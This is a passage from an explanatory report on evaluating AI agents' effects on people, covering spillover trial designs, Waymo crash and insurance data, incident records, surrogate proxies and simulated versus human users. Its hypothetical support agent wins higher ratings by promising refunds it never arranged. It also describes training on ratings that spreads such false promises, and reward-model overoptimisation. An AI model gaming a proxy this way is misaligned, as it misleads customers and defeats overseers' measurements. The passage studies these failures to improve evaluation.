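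Let $Y(1,p)$ be the average wait of users in towns where a share $p$ of people have agents, and $Y(0,p)$ the average wait of non-users there. $Y(0,0)$ is the average wait in towns with no agents. The names in the last column come from the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran, who worked out in 2008 how to estimate these effects. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) briefly defines all four.

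| Comparison | Minutes saved | At 50% adoption | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with non-users in the same town | $Y(0,p) - Y(1,p)$ | 3.5 | Direct effect |
| Non-users with people in towns without agents | $Y(0,0) - Y(0,p)$ | −1.5 | Indirect effect |
| Users with people in towns without agents | $Y(0,0) - Y(1,p)$ | 2.0 | Total effect |
| Everyone with people in towns without agents | $Y(0,0) - [pY(1,p) + (1-p)Y(0,p)]$ | 0.25 | Overall effect |

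The direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect, so harm to non-users makes the direct effect larger. An agent could therefore score well in an ordinary trial just by making everyone else wait. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) explains that without interference, the indirect effect is zero and the direct and total effects are the same.

These names are easy to mix up because some economists use "total causal effect" for what the table calls the overall effect. A report on agents can reduce the confusion by using "effect on users", "effect on non-users" and "effect on everyone".

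### Randomising towns and then people

A two-stage experiment can measure all four effects. Researchers first randomly choose what share of people in each town will get agents, with the share set to zero in some towns. They then randomly choose which people in each town get them. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) calls this a randomised saturation design, where saturation means the share of people who get the treatment.

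Simpler designs miss some of the effects. If every town has 50 per cent adoption, researchers can measure only the gap between users and non-users. If each town has either no agents or an agent for everyone, they can measure the effect of full adoption, but the towns with agents have no non-users to study. If some towns have no agents and the rest have 50 per cent adoption, they can measure the harm to non-users, but only at that level of adoption.

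The harm may change as adoption rises. In the taxi example, a trial with more levels might produce these results:

| Share with agents | Users' wait | Non-users' wait | Gap in the same town | Users' gain | Non-users' gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 12.0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 9.5 | 12.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 11.2 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −3.0 | −0.15 |

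As adoption grows from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap in waiting times between users and non-users widens, and the average gain turns into a loss. The people who switch to agents, a quarter of the town, each wait 2.3 minutes less (11.2 minutes instead of 13.5). But existing users wait 1.2 minutes longer, and the remaining non-users 1.5 minutes longer.

The same reasoning works for small changes. If $g_1(p)$ and $g_0(p)$ are the gains of users and non-users, the average gain is $G(p) = p\,g_1(p) + (1-p)\,g_0(p)$, and it changes with adoption at the rate

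$$G'(p) = \big[g_1(p) - g_0(p)\big] + \big[p\,g_1'(p) + (1-p)\,g_0'(p)\big]$$

The first bracket is what people gain by switching, and the second is how their switching affects everyone else. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) proves a more general version of this result. A passenger deciding whether to get an agent needs only the first bracket, while a council deciding whether to subsidise agents needs both.

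The German petrol study wasn't randomised, but it also compared whole markets. Comparing only adopters with their neighbours would have missed any increase that both had made.

### What a two-stage trial needs

Two-stage trials are expensive because they need many towns. People in one town share the same taxis and roads, so their waits tend to be similar, and each extra person in the town adds little information about how it differs from other towns. If two people in the same town have outcomes with a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ people there are worth about

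$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people when researchers compare towns. With 200 people and a correlation of only 0.05, that comes to about 18. Baird and colleagues also show that using more levels of adoption has a price: researchers learn more about how the effects vary, but their estimate of the average effect across all levels gets less precise.

The design also assumes that agents in one town don't affect people in another. But taxi drivers might leave a town without agents for one where agents offer them more work, and passengers in the town they left would then wait longer too. The trial would underestimate the harm to non-users, because its baseline would include some of that harm. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) gives a similar example, in which an urban renewal programme draws investment away from other towns. Researchers can test for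 effects between towns by checking whether waits in towns without agents vary with distance from towns with many agents.

A further assumption is that only the number of users matters, not who they are. This could fail if, for instance, most users lived next to the station, where the taxis wait. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers can estimate direct and indirect effects without assuming this, but they need some extra assumption to work out how uncertain the estimates are. Baird and colleagues assume only that, on average, who the users are doesn't matter.

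Researchers can also easily get the level of adoption wrong. Baird and colleagues describe a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80 per cent of those, so the true saturation across the neighbourhood was 20 per cent. Researchers testing agents could make the same mistake if they counted only the people who had signed up. Those who never signed up may also include the people who lose most, such as passengers without a smartphone, so researchers need to measure their waits as well.

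A company that works in only one town can randomise weeks instead of towns, switching the agents on in some weeks and off in others. But one week can affect the next. A passenger who gave up on taxis during a week with agents may still be taking the bus a week later.

### Asking people what others' use costs them

When researchers can't change how many people use a product, they can still ask people what such a change would be worth to them. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues did this for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using real-money experiments with American college students.

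Their method measures how much somebody would need to be paid to give up the product while everyone else keeps it, and how much they would need if the people around them gave it up too. The second amount can be negative, which means the person would pay for everybody to stop.

In the taxi example, suppose that everyone in a town has an agent and waits 12.5 minutes. If only one person gave up their agent, that person would wait 16.5 minutes. If everyone did, they would all wait 12.0. Someone who values a minute at \$1 would want \$4 per trip to be the only one to give up their agent, but would pay 50 cents per trip for the whole town to stop using agents. The sum of these amounts, \$4.50 per trip, is what other people's agents cost a person who doesn't have one.

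The usual measure of a product's value to its users relies on the first question, so it would record a benefit of \$4 per trip for people who would be better off if the agents didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern on average for both platforms. Students wanted to be paid to leave by themselves, but would have paid for everyone to leave together.

The method is much cheaper than randomising towns, and it measures people's own valuations instead of minutes. But it works only if people can judge what would happen if everyone stopped. Students have a fair idea of what a month without Instagram would be like, but a taxi passenger who doesn't know that agents exist may blame the wait on the weather and would have no reason to pay to be rid of them.

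### Injuries from driverless taxis

Some of the best data on how automated systems affect bystanders come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. If one of its taxis hits a pedestrian, there will usually be a record, even though she didn't order the taxi and may not have noticed that it had no driver.

Waymo's regularly updated web page *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes that injured someone with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance.

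| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo funds and conducts this research itself. The method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figures because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

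Waymo's page has no separate figure for people in other cars. It counts a crash if anyone in it was hurt, and the federal reports Waymo relies on give only the worst injury, not the number of people injured. Airbag deployments offer a rough substitute. Crashes in which an airbag went off in the Waymo were 95 per cent rarer than for human-driven cars. Crashes in which airbags went off only in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were rarer by a little over half. Other road users seem to have benefited, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

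#### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, paid for a separate study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies have to report minor crashes that most drivers would not, so the researchers read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They compared the 64 Waymo crashes that met this standard with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, and its injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

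The study is inconclusive for pedestrians and cyclists. In the table, a rate ratio of 1 means Waymo and human drivers had the same crash rate.

| Crash with a | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

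Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance, which helps, but the two studies also compare against very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark works out at 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. The human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study is 0.08, even though it includes crashes without injuries. For cyclists, the rates are 0.24 and 0.05.

Some of this gap arises because Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes, and because their benchmark covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. San Francisco and its surroundings account for about 12 per cent of the human miles in their benchmark, but 30 per cent of Waymo's miles up to June 2026. Waymo's benchmark therefore probably better reflects the streets its cars use.

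At the human rates in Teoh and colleagues' study, 271.3 million miles would produce about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists. That would still be a reduction of about 70 per cent for pedestrians, but the difference for cyclists could easily be chance. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians is therefore stronger than the evidence that they injure fewer cyclists.

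#### What critics say

Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer occupants who could be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anybody involved, and that airbags go off in empty cars too. The objection matters little for pedestrians and cyclists, since an empty car can hit them just as hard.

The human baseline is another concern because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat the average without driving as well as a careful person. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a difference in death rates to be detectable.

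Robotaxis may also add traffic. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by over 80 per cent before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but this is the wrong test. What matters is how many of its miles replace human driving. If its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, the total number rises whenever fewer than 18 in every 100 Waymo miles replace a mile that a person would have driven. A taxi that drives empty to its next passenger, or carries someone who would have taken the train, doesn't replace any. (This assumes that the replaced miles are about as risky as the average human-driven mile.)

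Finally, Waymo's crash comparison leaves out bystanders in crashes where nothing touched its car, because police records don't count such vehicles among those involved. If a cyclist swerves round a stopped Waymo and hits a van, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, since they also cause crashes that they aren't part of, but nobody is measuring the harm to bystanders from the crashes that Waymo's cars cause in this way.

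A two-stage trial could in principle measure this effect by counting all injuries in districts with and without driverless taxis, but at present the effect would be far too small to distinguish from random year-to-year variation. If every million Waymo miles caused one extra injury crash of this kind, that would cancel about a third of the reduction Waymo reports, which is roughly three injury crashes per million miles. Yet it would have added only 13 or 14 crashes in the San Francisco area in 2024, when police there recorded about 11,500 drivers in injury crashes.

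Until there are many more driverless cars, looking for these crashes one at a time is more practical. Federal rules have required companies to report some crashes that their cars may have contributed to without contact, so researchers could count those separately and read the descriptions.

### Insurance claims

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. These claims come from people who say that an insured driver injured them or damaged their property, so they leave out most of the driver's own losses. According to Human Progress, which quotes the announcement, there were nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers.

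The comparison group came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims, adjusted for the postcodes where Waymo drives. The study also made a stricter comparison with cars from 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Against these cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent (Waymo, 2024). They are a better baseline for a city where most people will soon be driving newer cars.

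Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If the true average over the same distance were seven, seeing only two would still be just about plausible, and the reduction would be 73 per cent instead of 92. Both claims were also still open when the study came out. The study covers 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of what Waymo has now driven, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, still relies on its results.

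The crash figures include every injury regardless of who was to blame, while a liability claim requires somebody to hold Waymo responsible. A driver who runs into the back of a Waymo and hurts his neck is counted in the crash figures but has little reason to make a claim. Claims also depend on people knowing their rights and having the time to pursue them. Their advantage is that they include the injured person's own account of the loss.

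### Smoother traffic for other drivers

The Waymo studies look for harm to other road users, but automated cars could also help them. Traffic jams often form without any obstacle, when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 cars with specially designed cruise control on a motorway near Nashville to test whether a few steadier cars could damp these waves for everyone behind them. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded the work, and carmakers including Nissan, Toyota and General Motors took part.

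In a road test of automated cars, roadside cameras tracked the other vehicles so that researchers could estimate how much fuel ordinary cars used at different distances behind an automated one. They reported signs of lower fuel use close behind the automated cars. This is a direct measure of a spillover, because the drivers behind had no part in the test.

As in a trial in a single town, the comparison group may also be affected. If the smoothing reaches cars further back, the estimate is too low. Cars close behind an automated one may also have been in a different part of the jam from the comparison cars, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Switching the automated controls on and off at random on different days would give a less biased estimate, but it would take many days because traffic varies so much from one morning to the next.

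### Incident records

Most AI agents have no equivalent of Waymo's crash data, so researchers have to rely on incident records that companies, regulators or volunteers compile. These are good for learning what kinds of harm can happen, but much worse for learning how often it happens.

Even the crash reports needed a lot of work before they could be counted. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from all companies and found that they described only 977 separate incidents, since several organisations could report the same one. Removing incidents that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving left 736. They judged 159 of these (22 per cent) serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Counting the original records would have given a number more than ten times as large.

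#### Missing denominators

A count of incidents can't show how risky an activity is without a measure of how much of that activity took place. American companies must report driverless crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail, so it is impossible to know how common crashes are for the other companies, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

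Researchers have found ways around this problem, but each has a drawback. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates the missing mileage from Waymo's share of the market. Two sources put that share at 49 and 68 per cent, so the 170 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2025 imply an industry total of between 250 and 347 million. Using the average of the two shares, the paper estimates that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage more than tripled. The number of incidents therefore almost doubled even though the rate fell. Part of the fall in the rate may be due to a rule change in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report many minor bumps.

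*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. It can therefore include every company, but it can't measure crash rates. If rear-end collisions make up a larger share of driverless crashes, driverless cars could be having more of them per mile or fewer crashes of other kinds.

For an agent that books appointments, the denominator might be the number of bookings or the number of times the agent changed something that belonged to somebody else. The second is better for studying bystanders, since most bookings don't affect them. Only the company has these figures, in its logs.

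#### People who don't know

Incident records also miss people who, like the removed gym member, may not know that an agent affected them. The OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases from the news, so it also leaves out incidents that go unreported, such as a lost place in a gym class that the agent's user never writes about.

Evaluators can find these people by checking what the agents did instead of starting from complaints. Suppose a booking agent makes 100,000 bookings in a year and the company receives 12 complaints from people who lost a place. Auditors draw 1,000 bookings at random from the logs, check each one with the business concerned, and find nine in which somebody lost a place. The estimate for the year is therefore about 900 cases, with a plausible range of roughly 400 to 1,700, so only about one case in 75 led to a complaint.

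The evaluators can also ask the nine people found in the audit what losing their place meant to them, and some will say they had forgotten about the class. For a baseline, the evaluators can check a similar sample of older bookings that humans made.

Records should also separate what an agent did from any harm that followed. The UK AI Security Institute did this in August 2026, when it reported unsanctioned actions in its tests but found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The OECD similarly distinguishes incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have.

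Eurasia Review's article argues that every record of a serious case should include any effect on third parties. It also describes voluntary American guidance from October 2026 that recommends telling the people affected. Notification would increase complaints even if harm stayed the same, so anyone comparing the years before and after would need an audit of the logs to tell whether harm had also increased.

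## Checking welfare claims against what happened to people

Few companies would phone a thousand businesses after every software update to find out which bookings deprived somebody of a place, because the work is slow. Evaluators will mostly rely on a proxy instead, such as a customer's rating at the end of a chat or a simulated user's assessment. Validation means testing whether a proxy agrees with outcomes measured independently in the people concerned. The test has to match how evaluators use the proxy, which is usually to decide whether a new agent is better than the old one.

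### Why correlation isn't enough

Suppose a clothes shop ends every support chat by asking the customer whether the problem is solved. The shop wants customers who are owed a refund to get it within 30 days. It checks the chats handled by its human staff and finds that 90 per cent of the customers who said yes got their refund, compared with 20 per cent of those who said no. The customer's answer therefore looks like a strong proxy for whether the refund arrives.

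The shop then brings in an AI agent, and the share of customers who say yes rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

| | Human staff | Agent, as the shop predicts | Agent, as it turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who say yes | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Refunded, of those who said yes | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Refunded, of those who said no | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Refunded overall | 62% | 76% | 60% |

The proxy rose by 20 points, while the refund rate fell by 2 points. The agent got some of its extra yeses by promising refunds it hadn't arranged. Its customers who said yes were still far more likely to get a refund than those who said no, so checking the correlation again wouldn't have caught the problem.

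Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. In a well-known case, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, showed that a surrogate endpoint can mislead doctors. People with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than people with few, and doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress these beats. The trial took patients whose irregular beats had responded to the drugs and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Although encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, they more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

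In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a criterion that such drugs fail. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

If a surrogate is valid, researchers who know its value for a person can't predict the outcome any better by also learning which treatment that person had. The shop's proxy fails this test because a customer who said yes had a 90 per cent chance of a refund from the staff but a 70 per cent chance from the agent.

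Researchers need the real outcome for both groups to check the criterion, so the surrogate saves no time in the first trial. It can save time in later trials if it also works for similar treatments. Researchers can get better evidence of this from a series of trials, by checking whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. The shop could do the same with updates to its agent. For each update, it would randomly send customers to the old or the new version and record the change in yeses and refunds. After ten updates, it would have some idea of how much refunds change when yeses rise by five points.

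A single surrogate often misses some of the ways in which a treatment works. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019 to combine several short-term measures into a surrogate index, which is the outcome that those measures predict:

$$\hat{Y} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_1, \dots, S_k, X]$$

Here $X$ is background information about the person. Researchers estimate the prediction from older records that contain both the short-term measures and the outcome, then compare the average index of people who did and didn't get the treatment. The result is right under three assumptions:

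- The two groups are comparable, for instance because researchers assigned people at random.
- The short-term measures together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- The measures predict the outcome in the new setting as they did in the old records.

Adding measures makes the second assumption more plausible. If customers who were given a false promise tend to write again within a week, an index that includes repeat contacts would reflect some of the harm. The third assumption would fail if the shop had changed its refund policy since the old records were made.

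An index also needs records that follow the same people from the short-term measures to the outcome. A shop may have these records for its customers, but nobody has them for bystanders like the removed gym member, so evaluators usually have to start by measuring the outcome itself for bystanders.

Simulated users' ratings also need to be checked against people's ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) does this with 909 real conversations between people and language models. Ratings from simulators trained by the paper's method matched people's ratings more closely than those from simulators that had only received instructions. This is useful for telling good conversations from bad ones, but it doesn't show that the simulators' ratings would change as people's would if a developer changed the assistant.

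*ConvApparel*, by Meshi, Balog and colleagues, lets researchers check whether a simulated shopper reacts to the quality of a recommender as people did. Participants shopped for clothes with either a good recommender or a deliberately bad one. The bad one misread keywords and used a deliberately poor search, according to a Google Research article about the dataset. Participants then reviewed their conversations and reported how satisfied and frustrated they had been at every turn.

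### People in place of simulated users

Most tests of customer-service agents use a simulated customer, and until recently few researchers had checked what happens when a real person plays the customer instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, a widely used set of 165 tasks for an airline and an online shop. Normally, a simulated customer asks the agent for something, such as a flight change, and software gives a reward of 1 if the agent leaves the company's database in the right state and 0 if it doesn't. The agent acts for the company, so the customer is a counterparty.

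Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The same agent then did the same tasks with 31 simulators.

The agent earned the reward 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. The conversations suggest that simulators made the agent's job easier, because they tended to supply everything at the start and politely try something else if the agent failed. People gave their details a little at a time and became curt when the agent made a mistake. About 29 per cent of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's.

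More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues combined six kinds of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored only 59.2. In a test on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to be vaguer and more irritable made it less polite, but it also became more hesitant than people are, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

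Simulators also gave the agent better marks than people did. When GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for whether the customer would use the agent again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

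The human figures have weaknesses too. The participants were pretending to be customers, and someone who has lost a real suitcase may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their part badly or answered the survey carelessly. This may have removed some of the most confused people, in which case 63.6 per cent is too high. But real customers don't have to learn what they want from a sheet of instructions, which could make the agent's job easier.

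### Rewards and customers' own judgements

Participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful. Of those with a reward of 1, they judged 67 per cent successful and the rest unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore slightly less likely to judge the agent successful when it earned the reward.

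This would matter a great deal to anyone who used the reward to choose between agents. If an agent earns the reward in a share $p$ of its conversations, and customers judge rewarded and unrewarded conversations successful at these rates, its success in their eyes is

$$S(p) = 0.67\,p + 0.706\,(1-p)$$

An agent with a 60 per cent pass rate would have a 68.4 per cent success rate, and one with an 80 per cent pass rate would have a 67.7 per cent success rate. A developer could therefore raise the pass rate by 20 points without making customers any better off.

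The calculation assumes that both agents make the same kinds of mistake, but real agents with such different pass rates probably wouldn't. The rates are also estimates, and if the 495 conversations are treated as independent, the gap between 67 and 70.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. The extra 20 points of reward could therefore accompany anything from a fall of about 2 points in customers' judgements to a rise of about 1 point.

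How the researchers coded the answers matters more. The survey offered five answers: the agent failed the task; it couldn't do the task because of a policy and explained this clearly; it made some progress; it completed the task; or it exceeded expectations. Zhou and colleagues merge these into "yes", "no" and "policy-constrained" without stating where partial progress goes, though their description of the 33 per cent suggests that they didn't count it as success. The 33 per cent may well also include correct refusals, such as when a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, because 81 per cent of the policy-constrained conversations earned the reward.

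If it does, the paper's other statistics imply that about 74 conversations were correct refusals and that 60 of these earned the reward. Counting them as successes changes the picture:

| Reward pass rate | Success if correct refusals don't count | Success if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.4% | 83.0% |
| 80% | 67.7% | 84.5% |

The better-scoring agent now comes out slightly ahead, but 20 points of reward still buy only 1.5 points of success. (The published figures would also fit a coding in which the 33 per cent leaves out the refusals, so settling this would take the original answers.)

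The column to use depends on the claim. Correctly refusing a refund is a success for an evaluator checking whether the agent follows the airline's rules, but an evaluator measuring the customer's welfare should still record that the customer did not get the refund.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from faults in τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that later audits found errors in the tasks and scoring of the version they used. People and simulators were given the same tasks, so these errors affect the comparison between them less than they affect the rewards themselves.

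### Which people simulators represent worst

An average over 451 people can hide a group for whom the proxy works badly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues looked for such groups in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), using 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o. They recruited participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Among the US participants, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

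They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and measured how far the agent's success with people differed from its success with simulated users at each level. The average of these gaps, weighted by how many tasks people did at each level, is the calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

| Participants | Success rate with people | Calibration error |
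|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulated users' average success rate was 50 per cent. A company that published this number would have been almost exactly right about speakers of Standard American English but would have overstated the rate for AAVE speakers by more than 10 percentage points. The agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong, such as exchanging the wrong item, in 39 per cent of AAVE speakers' tasks, compared with 25 per cent for speakers of Standard American English.

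The gap in success between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, though only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Since every AAVE speaker was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was white, the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

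Part of the calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, then used those same results as the simulator's score. A task that succeeds 20 per cent of the time with any user fails all five runs about a third of the time. It is then scored as having no chance of success, so people will seem to do better on it than simulated users. This helps explain why people succeeded on 30.8 per cent of the tasks that simulated users always failed. It doesn't explain the difference between the two American groups, who faced the same tasks and the same simulated scores.

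Small changes to the simulator's instructions improved its fit for some groups and worsened it for others. Asking it to be less polite lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and home city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. An evaluator who tunes a simulator to fit one group therefore has to recheck it for the others.

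### The case for keeping simulators

Zhou and colleagues still consider simulated users valuable for developing agents quickly and for running repeatable tests, provided that researchers check the simulations against real people. A developer can try an idea on 165 tasks with simulated users in a morning, but few could recruit 451 people for every idea.

Their own results give this some support. Some simulators came close to people on whether the agent succeeded, but not on how the conversation felt. Across difficulty levels, the agent's success rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B as simulators differed from those with people by an average of about 9 points, while the rates with different groups of people differed from each other by 8.

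Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, are more optimistic about simulators. They watched 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then had language models with matching personas repeat the tasks. The models agreed well with the people they imitated on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted. A high score can be misleading, because if 82 per cent of people bought something, always guessing "buy" would also score 0.9. But in only about 2 per cent of cases did the person and the matching model choose the same product. That might not matter to a designer testing whether shoppers can get through the checkout, but a welfare measure needs to capture whether they got the right product.

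The simulated shoppers also rated their satisfaction lower than people did, while GPT-5.1 in Zhou and colleagues' study gave higher ratings than people did. Simulators can err in either direction, so evaluators need to measure the error in each new setting.

The strongest reason to keep simulators for broad comparisons is that a simulator still ranks agents correctly if it inflates every agent's score by the same amount. This is plausible, but neither τ-bench study tests it, because each tested only one agent with people. The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing two agents from papers that used different simulators could mistake that difference for an improvement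 in the agent.

Evaluators can also combine the two sources. They run the simulator on all $N$ tasks, have people do a random sample of $n$ of them, and correct the simulator's average by the average difference on the sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (H_i - S_i)$$

Evaluators can correct a simulator's results by having people do some of the same tasks. Suppose the simulated success rate is 78 per cent over 1,000 tasks. On the 150 tasks that people also did, the simulated rate is 77 per cent and the rate with people is 64 per cent. Subtracting this 13-point difference from 78 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 65 per cent. The correction removes the simulator's average error whatever its size, but the simulator saves work only if it is good at predicting which tasks will fail. Otherwise, the estimate is about as uncertain as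 one based on the 150 human results alone.

### When a proxy becomes a training target

Developers want to train agents on any proxy that has passed its tests. This training can make the tests out of date, because they covered how agents behaved beforehand.

Suppose customers' ratings match their welfare perfectly in 999 conversations out of 1,000. In those 999, both average 6 out of 10 and typically vary by about a point. In the remaining conversation, the agent makes a false promise that earns a rating of 9 and leaves the customer's welfare at 2. Training the agent on the ratings then makes false promises common.

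| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a false promise | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average rating | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Average welfare | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Correlation between rating and welfare | 0.98 | −0.71 |

The evaluators made no mistake when they measured a correlation of 0.98, because false promises were then too rare to affect it.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022 using reward models, which score answers in place of a person. Collecting fresh human judgements throughout would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for the human and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and tracked how the large model's score changed.

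In one method, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small model picks the best. If $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, the large model's score changed roughly as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The small model's score kept rising throughout, so it gave no sign of the peak. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline without preventing it. The experiment contained no people, so it shows how the failure happens but not how soon it would happen with real users.

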